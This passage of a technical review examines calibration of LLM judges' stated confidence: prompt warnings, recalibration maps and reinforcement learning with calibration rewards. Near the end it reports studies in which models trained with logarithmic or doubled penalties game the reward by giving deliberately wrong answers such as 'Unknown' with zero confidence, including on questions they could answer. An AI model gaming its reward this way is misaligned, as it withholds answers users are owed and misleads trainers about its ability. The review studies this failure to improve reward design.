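The older judges may have lost accuracy because of the warning's wording. Its second half states that a claim that seems false often has a valid reading that makes it true. A judge that follows this advice too readily will accept unsupported claims. Removing the warning from the full prompt restored 1.3 to 1.6 points of balanced accuracy for four of the five older judges, which fits this explanation. The explanation remains a guess, however, because Hsiao doesn't report how often each judge answered True.

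The same half of the warning also makes it unclear how far the results generalise. With the baseline prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially overconfident when it gave claims a low probability of being true, and the warning targets this error. Hsiao does not say whether he wrote the warning before or after seeing such results. The second sample came from the same nine tasks, so it can't show whether the warning would work on a task where judges are too confident in True.

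### More information or only lower numbers

A warning could improve calibration just by making an overconfident judge state lower confidence overall. Its confidence would then be no better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones, and anyone with labelled verdicts could have made the same correction afterwards.

Hsiao's oracle balanced accuracy can help to show whether a warning only lowers the judge's confidence or improves how well its probabilities separate true claims from false ones. The measure is the highest balanced accuracy that any cut-off on P(True) achieves on the test data, regardless of the judge's verdicts. If the warning only lowers confidence, all the probabilities move towards 0.5 but keep their order, so the measure stays the same. It can rise only if the new probabilities separate the claims better.

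The study shows oracle balanced accuracy, the balanced accuracy at the best cut-off, only in a graph, but its other results roughly limit how much the full prompt could have improved it for the newer judges. The best cut-off always does at least as well as the verdicts, so it must give at least 81.9% on average with the baseline prompt. Hsiao reports that the gap between the best cut-off and the verdicts nearly vanished for these judges with the full prompt. Their verdicts then averaged 82.5%, so the figure for the best cut-off can't have been much higher. The full prompt therefore improved the sorting of claims by no more than about 0.6 points, while it cut the calibration error by more than a quarter. Most of the gain in calibration seems to come from a change in the overall level of the stated confidence.

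The vanishing gap is an ambiguous sign. Hsiao treats it as a good one, because the verdict then loses none of the information in the confidence. But a judge that states 71% on every verdict also has a gap of zero, since its P(True) is always 0.71 or 0.29 and the best cut-off reproduces the verdicts.

Oracle balanced accuracy shows only whether changing some verdicts would make the judge more accurate. A user who sends doubtful cases to a person needs to know which verdicts are more likely to be wrong, even if none is worth reversing. AUROC for right against wrong verdicts would measure this, but Hsiao doesn't report it. The Brier score fell in 67 of the 90 combinations of judge and task, clearly in 38 of them, and never clearly rose. This is good evidence that the probabilities improved overall, but better calibration alone could have lowered the score.

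In one experiment, asking the model to be cautious did improve discrimination. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to count objects, first with a plain prompt and then with one telling it to be very cautious and give most answers a low confidence. With the plain prompt, the model stated 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time. With the cautious prompt, about 90% of the answers with a stated confidence of 100% were right, as were about 10% of those with a stated confidence of 10%. AUROC rose by 29% and ECE fell by 16%.

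Clustering could explain this result. If a model gives nearly all its answers 100% confidence, a crude instruction to lower most of those scores makes it choose which ones to lower, and that choice can reflect information that the uniform 100% had hidden. The same could have happened in Hsiao's experiment, where the warning alone raised GPT-4.1's spread from 53.5% to 83.7%. But the SteerConf result comes from a single task on which an old model answered questions rather than judging them, and its scores were extremely clustered. Judges that already use more of the scale would have less to gain from such an instruction.

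A warning can also make calibration worse. All ten of Hsiao's judges improved when warned to be less confident, so they were probably overconfident on AggreFact. A judge that states 95% confidence on easy cases and is right on 94% of them is already well calibrated, and the same warning would make it underconfident. Before using such a prompt, a user would need some labelled verdicts to check that the judge is overconfident on the task.

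### The claimed shift from token probabilities to stated confidence

Hsiao claims more broadly that stated confidence used to be a weaker signal than token probabilities but is now the stronger one on recent commercial models. The evidence is a comparison on SummEval with G-Eval, a 2023 method that uses token probabilities. G-Eval asks the judge for a rating from 1 to 5 and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the judge gives probabilities of 10% to a rating of 3, 70% to 4 and 20% to 5, the score is 4.1.

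For each article, Hsiao measured how closely the scores' ranking of the summaries matched the experts' ranking. The experts agreed with each other far more about consistency than about relevance, and a judge's match with them usually drops on the more subjective qualities. Hsiao calls a signal more robust to subjectivity if its match drops less. G-Eval was more robust for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and stated confidence was more robust for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The stated scores also matched the experts better with each new model, while G-Eval's match went up and down.

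This is weak evidence for a general shift, because it covers only four models from one company and measures each signal's robustness for each model across only three qualities. A signal can also look robust because it does badly on everything, so the match with the experts is more informative than the robustness result.

The comparison also changes several things at once. G-Eval's judge gives a rating from 1 to 5, while the other judges choose True or False, follow a detailed rubric and, in the full version, argue for both sides. A cleaner test would use one prompt and compare the stated confidence with the token probability of the verdict. The newer models also return probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, down from twenty, so G-Eval may sometimes miss the probabilities of some ratings.

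Other results only partly fit a turning point in late 2025. On JudgeBench, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence already had a lower ECE than token probability for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both in Hsiao's older group. The older evidence on discrimination does favour token probabilities. Jung and colleagues found that they separated GPT-4-turbo's good verdicts from its bad ones much better than stated confidence did. If there has been a shift, it is more likely in discrimination than in calibration.

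Landesberg's test of a GPT-5 judge supports a shift of this kind, though on only 490 pairs. In the group where the judge's stated probability that reply A was better averaged 17%, A was better in 12% of pairs. In the group where it averaged 88%, A was better in 76%. The token probabilities were much worse at separating the pairs where A was better from the rest. A was better in 31% of the pairs where they averaged 3%, and in 61% of those where they averaged 98%.

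A stronger argument for stated confidence is that many commercial models don't return token probabilities. According to Hsiao's list, Claude models never have. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them, o1 and GPT-5 don't, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do so only in some configurations. The entry for GPT-5 seems to conflict with Landesberg's experiment, so access may depend on the exact version or settings. For most new commercial models, the practical choice is between stated confidence and repeated samples.

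Hsiao used one reply per verdict to keep costs low, which is sensible for large evaluations, and did not test repeated samples. But a judge that argues both sides writes a much longer reply than one that answers straight away, so several short replies might cost no more than one debate. When Xiong and colleagues compared agreement among five samples with a single stated confidence on GPT-3.5, using the reasoning prompt for both, the average AUROC was 0.730 for agreement and 0.564 for stated confidence. That was an old model answering questions, and the earlier comparisons on judges gave mixed results. Still, without a repeated-sampling baseline, Hsiao's results can't show that stated confidence is the best signal available from a closed model.

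### Newer models and better calibration

If newer models follow prompts better, they might also state better confidences without any special prompt. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models as question answerers rather than judges. Each model answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt explains that a confidence of 25 means a random guess among the four options.

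The last column of the table gives, for reference, the calculated Brier score a model would have if it always stated its own average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
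| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

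ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their main example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had by far the worst Brier score although it was one of the newest Google models. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and its closest counterpart in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from a different product line. Between models of the same line, every newer release had a better Brier score than the one before. The clearest exception in calibration itself is Claude Opus 4.5, whose ECE was slightly worse than that of Opus 4.1.

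The study compares the models with a score of 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five models did worse, but the comparison is misleading because each answer is more uncertain for a model that is right two thirds of the time than for one that is right a quarter of the time. Compared with the constant in the last column, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was useful, even though its Brier score is above 0.1875. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than a single fixed number, and Flash-Lite's was much worse. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by about twice as much.

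Five of these models also appear in Hsiao's study, where the trend for the three Claude Sonnet models is the opposite. From Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 to 4.6, the ECE on the 200 questions fell from 0.169 to 0.110 to 0.096. On AggreFact with the baseline prompt, the adaptive ECE of the same three models as judges rose from 8.4% to 9.1% to 10.2%. These increases are small and may partly be noise, but the Sonnet models' improvement in calibration when answering questions didn't carry over to judging.

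Accuracy may explain part of the difference. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 answered far more of the 200 questions correctly than Sonnet 4 did, and higher accuracy alone can lower the ECE of an overconfident model. On AggreFact, the three models' balanced accuracy stayed at about 81%, so accuracy gains did not lower their calibration error there. The two Gemini Pro models improved in both studies, with the adaptive ECE on AggreFact falling from 17.7% to 13.1%. A new release can make a judge's stated confidence better or worse calibrated, so a user who switches models has to measure calibration again on their own task.

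## Correcting stated confidence with labelled verdicts

A recalibration map is a function g that turns a judge's stated confidence c into a corrected probability g(c), without changing the prompt or the model. To fit one, the user collects verdicts labelled correct or incorrect, chooses a family of functions, and picks the function in it whose corrected probabilities best match the labels. The user then applies g to the stated confidence of each new verdict. Testing the map requires a separate set of labelled verdicts, because a flexible map can fit noise in the first set.

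### Three kinds of map

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compares the three usual families of correction. Two of them work on the logit of the confidence c, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and use the function σ to turn a logit back into a probability.

- Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T: g(c) = σ(logit(c) / T).
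- Platt scaling is a logistic regression with a slope a and a shift b: g(c) = σ(a · logit(c) + b).
- Isotonic regression assumes only that g never decreases. It starts from the share of right verdicts at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order.

The table shows all three methods applied to an invented judge that got 140 of 200 labelled verdicts right. Its accuracy is 70%, but its average confidence is 86.5%. The best-fitting parameters are T = 2.25 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.58 and b = −0.29 for Platt scaling.

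| Stated | Verdicts | Right | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 55% | 59% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 40 | 65% | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| 85% | 30 | 60% | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 60 | 75% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| 95% | 50 | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Isotonic regression merged the 80% and 85% confidence levels because the judge was right less often at 85% than at 80%. The two smooth maps kept the levels separate, which amounts to treating that reversal as chance.

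Temperature scaling can't move a confidence across 50%. So if a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling is at least 0.5 minus its accuracy. Shen observed this limit in eight of 22 combinations of model and question set, where small models answered questions rather than judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its ECE was 0.283 after temperature scaling and 0.060 after Platt scaling, which can also shift the logit. The limit can affect judges too, because a strict scoring rule can put their accuracy below 50%. In the JudgeBench results of Tian and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 42% of the pairs, so if it always stated more than 50%, no temperature could have brought its ECE below 0.08.

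A stated confidence of 100% is also a problem because its logit is infinite. Replacing 100% with 99.9999% gives a logit of 13.8, while 95% has a logit of only 2.9. A temperature that lowers 100% to 80% therefore lowers 95% to 57%, and nothing in the judge's behaviour justifies that gap. *Pinocchio* (2026) avoids this by fitting the logistic regression to the confidence itself instead of its logit.

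### Why the ranking stays the same

If the correction map g is strictly increasing, the verdicts keep their order, because g(c₁) is greater than g(c₂) exactly when c₁ is greater than c₂. AUROC therefore can't change. The map can't improve triage either, because any group of verdicts that a user could select with a threshold on the corrected scores, they could also select with a threshold on the original ones.

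A large gain in calibration can do little for triage. In Shen's results for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.401 to 0.067 but left AUROC at 0.519. Roughly 60% of the answers with a corrected confidence of 60% are right, but the corrected scores barely help to find the wrong ones.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because it creates ties. A map with more inputs can change it more. *Pinocchio* includes a version that uses the length of the reply as well as the stated confidence, so two replies with the same confidence can get different corrected scores. Fitting a separate map for each kind of task can also change the combined ranking. If 90% becomes 70% on coding and 85% becomes 95% on mathematics, the mathematics verdict now ranks above the coding one, although the order within each task stays the same.

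### Judges that state only a few different numbers

Stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers, which limits what a map can do. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight different values, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values made up on average 92% of Qwen3-32B's stated confidences and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

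These were classification tasks, but a judge that chooses between "faithful" and "unfaithful" does much the same thing. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy on the film reviews had to reject 39.7% of the labels. The next lower threshold available rejected 23.6% and gave 97.9% accuracy.

If a judge states only five distinct confidence values, the map consists of five numbers, and the labels are spread unevenly over them. Suppose 200 labelled verdicts include 100 at 95% confidence and four at 60%. If the judge is right 80% of the time at 95%, the estimate for that level has a standard error of 4 points. The estimate at 60% has a standard error of about 25 points. Platt scaling works better for rare values because it fits one curve to all the labels, but it relies on that curve having the right shape.

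Isotonic regression further reduces the already small number of distinct confidence levels. In Shen's experiments, it cut them from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all. The two methods had similar expected calibration error (ECE), so a user who looked only at ECE would not notice the difference.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy that needs token probabilities. They average over all the digits the model could have written in each position, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the stated number, such as "95". On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. But average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23, so the finer scores still need a calibration map.

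The method also treats the two digits as independent, which can produce misleading scores. If a model is equally likely to write 85 or 90 and writes 90, the tens digit averages 8.5 and the units digit is 0, so the score is 85. If it writes 85, the units digit is 5, so the score is 90.

### Using a map on a different task

Reusing a map fitted on one task would avoid the expense of labelling the next. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, using 13 judges: eight small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four newer open models with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges scored answers from eight question sets, or domains: school mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarisation, coding and common misconceptions. Each domain has 40 answers, all written by a small Qwen model.

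The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be scored, and rated that answer's correctness with a single number from 0 to 1. That number serves as the probability that the answer is correct, so the judge gave no separate verdict.

The researchers split the answers in each domain into a set of 24 and a set of 16. They fitted a map on the 24 from one domain and tested it on the 24 from another. As an alternative, they fitted a map directly on the 16 remaining labelled answers in the new domain. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains give 448 transfers. The table shows the averages, with Brier scores calculated from the reported changes.

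| Correction | Labels used | Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Platt | 24, old task | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24, old task | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature | 24, old task | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature | about 168, seven other tasks | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt | 16, new task | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16, new task | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

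Platt scaling and temperature scaling both did better when fitted to 16 labels from the task being judged than to 24 labels from a different task. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) are less informative, because even a perfectly calibrated judge would often have an ECE of around 0.15 on 24 test answers in four bins.

Temperature scaling's success is less impressive when compared with a judge that always states 50%, which needs no labels and has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any task. A high temperature pulls every confidence towards 50%, so it protects against a bad score on almost any task. These judges were so overconfident that moving towards 50% usually helped. Afrin and Shihab also replaced a stated 1.0 with 0.999999. Correcting that value requires a very high temperature, which pushes all the other confidences close to 50%.

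Platt scaling fails in a different way, because its shift b is fitted to how often answers are right on the old task. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope was close to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability. If 10% of the answers are right on the old task and 70% on the new one, a map that always returns 10% has a Brier score of 0.57 on the new task. Radharapu and colleagues' linear probe seems to have had a milder version of this problem on RewardBench.

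Transferring corrections between tasks did more damage to the judge that was better calibrated to begin with. The four newer open models had an average Brier score of 0.299 without correction. Platt maps fitted on other tasks raised it by 0.018 on average and worsened the score in 55% of transfers, while maps fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Transferred Platt maps raised its score by 0.052, and maps from the new task lowered it by 0.052 without worsening any case. The Claude result covers only one judge and 56 transfers, but a plausible reason is that a correction from another task is more likely to do harm when there is less to correct.

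The set-up probably makes the judges look worse than they are. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each answer. The label for a mathematics answer depends on its last number, which in a longer solution comes after the cut, so the judge may not have seen it. The judges also had to rate how correct each answer was, and could reasonably give 0.5 to an answer that was half right. For the summaries, a small language model decided 65% of the labels. None of these problems obviously favours one correction over another, and a second run with answers from a Llama model gave similar results. Temperature scaling on 16 labels from the new task was again the best method.

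Some methods use unlabelled cases from the new task to adapt a map. One gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. It made no difference here because questions from different domains had so little in common that every old case got nearly the same weight. Another estimates from the unlabelled scores how common right answers are in the new domain. It produced a worse average Brier score than no correction.

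### Why a difference in accuracy is a poor guide

When a judge's accuracy differs between two tasks, whether a calibration map from the old task is safe to reuse on the new one depends on why accuracy changed. If the judge is right 70% of the time on the old task and 54% on the new one, the map may still be safe, so comparing accuracy is a natural check but not a sufficient one.

Suppose a judge always states its confidence as either 95% or 60%. On the old task, it is right 90% of the time when it states 95% and 50% of the time when it states 60%, so the map changes 95% to 90% and 60% to 50%. The table shows the results of applying this map to two new tasks.

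| Task | Share of verdicts at 95% | Right at 95% | Right at 60% | Accuracy | Mean corrected confidence | ECE of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| New task A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| New task B | 50% | 58% | 50% | 54% | 70% | 0.16 |

Accuracy falls by 16 points on both new tasks. On task A, more of the cases are hard, and the judge lowers its stated confidence to match, giving 60% on a larger share of cases. Verdicts at each confidence level are right as often as before, so the map is exact. On task B, the judge gives a confidence of 95% on the same share of cases as on the old task, but those verdicts are right far less often, and the map is off by 32 points on half of the verdicts.

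Afrin and Shihab prove that the map's calibration error on the new task is at least

|change in accuracy| − |change in mean corrected confidence|,

provided that the corrected confidence matched accuracy on average on the old task. The bound is 0 for task A and 0.16 for task B. It is only a lower limit, and a map can fail even when accuracy doesn't change. In their own example, a judge states 25% or 75% equally often and both are exactly right on the old task. On the new task the two are reversed, so 25% means 75%. Half of the answers are correct on both tasks, but the map is now off by 50 points on every one.

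The experimental results agree with the theory. Over the 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second set of answers, the correlation was 0.09. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new task, which the user could instead use to fit a new map.

Shen's question-answering experiments show the same dependence on the task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Fitting one temperature per task wasn't enough either, as it gave an average ECE of 0.155, compared with 0.157 for one temperature shared by all models and tasks. Fitting one for each model on each task gave 0.072. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), which corrects judges' ratings, lists fitting one correction across different tasks as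 an open problem.

### How many labels a correction needs

The number of labels needed depends on how far the judge's stated confidence is from its accuracy. An accuracy of 70% estimated from 16 labels has a standard error of about 11 points. Sixteen labels were enough in Afrin and Shihab's experiment because many of the judges were off by much more than that. For a judge that is overconfident by 5 points, a correction fitted on 16 labels could easily increase the error. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 labels, and this corrects only the average stated confidence. Correcting each confidence level separately takes about that many labels at each level.

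Shen fitted every map on 200 labels. After Platt scaling, ECE on the test questions was between 0.015 and 0.116. Shen writes that Platt scaling improved calibration in every case, but it raised the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B on ARC from 0.023 to 0.033. The model was already well calibrated, so the map probably added little except noise from the 200 labels.

Guaranteeing a limit on errors takes more labels than fitting a map. The same model answered 91.8% of the ARC questions correctly, yet 200 labels were too few to certify an error rate below 10%. Sixteen errors in 200 answers, for example, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. At a limit of 20%, Shen could certify three of the 22 combinations. For all five models tested, a threshold chosen on ARC exceeded the 20% limit on TruthfulQA, by 1 to 31 points.

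*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each judge added to a panel can bring information but also uses up labels, both for fitting the correction and for checking whether the larger panel is worth having.

Before crediting the judge with a good corrected score, a user should also check what result the labels give without the judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' ratings, not their stated confidences, with ratings from workers. Calibrating the judges' scores brought the estimated share of acceptable outputs to within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' figure. A constant fitted to the same labels, without using the judges' scores, came about as close.

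## Training models to state calibrated confidence

A recalibration map corrects a number that the judge has already written, whereas training changes the model itself, so it can learn to give different numbers to verdicts it used to rate the same. In nearly all the experiments on such training, researchers trained models to answer questions, and only Li and colleagues trained judges.

### The RLCR reward

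Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a question, a program scores each reply, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

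y − (q − y)².

A right answer at 0.7 earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one at 0.7 earns −0.49. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability, which gives an average reward of p². At p = 0.7 this is 0.49. Claiming certainty (q = 1) or understating the confidence at q = 0.4 lowers it to 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. The reward still favors accuracy, because p² grows with p. An answer with a 50% chance of being right gets at most 0.25 on average.

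*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. An accepted answer is worth 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and a rejected answer is worth 0. Averaging this value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives y − (q − y)². The reward therefore measures how useful the confidence is for deciding which answers to accept when the user's threshold isn't known in advance.

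### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model could not reliably answer many of them. The test questions kept all the necessary paragraphs. The table also gives averages over six other question sets, on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

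| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness stated almost 100% confidence in every answer, since its accuracy and its ECE add up to 1 on HotpotQA. It was never trained to state a confidence, and the researchers got one by adding a request after its finished answer. But when they gave it RLCR's prompt, including the discussion of possible errors, its ECE on HotpotQA only fell to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that discussion, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

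The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained on labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right. It comes close to RLCR on HotpotQA. On the other sets, the two have similar ECEs, but RLCR separates right answers from wrong ones much better. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on those sets is still large. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and access to the reference answers graded four of the six sets, so some of the measured error may come from the grading.

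Damani and colleagues didn't compare RLCR with recalibrated token probabilities or with agreement among repeated samples, though both comparisons would have been useful. The answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than RLCR's, but an ECE of 0.36. A recalibration map could have corrected most of that ECE without changing the ranking.

Training on mathematics with RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifier had the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). A variant that first imitated written examples of uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC, but its accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell to 43.8%, partly because it had started to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

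The size of the benefit also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### When a calibration penalty favours wrong answers

The squared penalty for a wrong answer is only slightly larger at 99% confidence (0.98) than at 90% (0.81). A logarithmic penalty is much stricter, at 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. It is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem the better choice for a badly overconfident judge. With this penalty, the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence.

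The problem is that the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and state a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated and gets a reward of 0. The table shows the average reward it would get for instead giving its best answer and stating the true probability that the answer is correct.

| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | RLCR with double penalty | Correctness plus logarithm | Squared penalty only |
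|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Wherever the entry is negative, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than the model's best answer. With the logarithm, this happens on every question where the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

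A larger bonus for right answers moves this point but never removes it. Let λ be the bonus, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at confidence q. If the model states the true probability p, its expected reward changes with p at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Better answers always pay more if this is never negative. For the squared penalty, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithm it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches 0. (The last line of the printed proof drops the λ and a minus sign, but the condition it arrives at is correct.)

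Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a random source with five outcomes and had to predict the next one. With the squared penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithm, it gave the invalid answer −1 with confidence 0 on nearly every question, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. The prompt had explicitly offered this option. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not default to invalid answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%, about 3 points below that of standard RLCR.

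Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same failure on ordinary questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with six rewards. When the model's chance of being right is below the figure in the second column, it earns more by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The figure of about 1% is calculated from the formula. HotpotQA-Modified lacks some of the sources, and DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems.

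| Reward | Wrong answers pay below | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | – | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithm | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
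| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithm | about 1% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 42.6% |
| Brier–log hybrid | never | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |

Doubling the squared penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on the easy HotpotQA questions and by 54% on the hard ones. Someone who cares more about calibration than accuracy might well double it without expecting any harm. On DeepMath, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to zero even on the easy problems, perhaps because the model learned to answer "Unknown" on the hard problems and then did the same on the rest.

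For a user, "Unknown" with confidence 0 can be better than a bad guess. But the model also answered "Unknown" to many questions it could have got right, since its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions fell by 42 points with the logarithmic reward.

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards without this loophole keep accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The hybrid is an exception on DeepMath, where it lost 13 to 20 points of accuracy. Its reward is c for a right answer at confidence c and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 with the correctness reward alone. The hybrid still rewards trying hard questions, but the incentive may be too weak for training to pick up.

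A logarithmic penalty is safe if it can't influence the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, treat the answer as fixed, and train only the confidence tokens. This suits a developer whose judge already gives good verdicts and only needs better confidence scores. When Damani and colleagues tried a squared penalty this way, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence had mostly settled near the average accuracy.

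Trained confidence should also be compared with agreement among repeated samples. On the trivia questions in *Rewarding Doubt*, the untrained Llama-3-8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586, while agreement among its samples had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. A trained model could therefore improve on the untrained model's stated confidence and still do worse than agreement.

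### Copying a number from repeated samples

Researchers can train a model to imitate examples that already contain calibrated confidence scores, instead of rewarding it for producing them. The labels only record whether an answer was right, so the researchers have to get these scores elsewhere.

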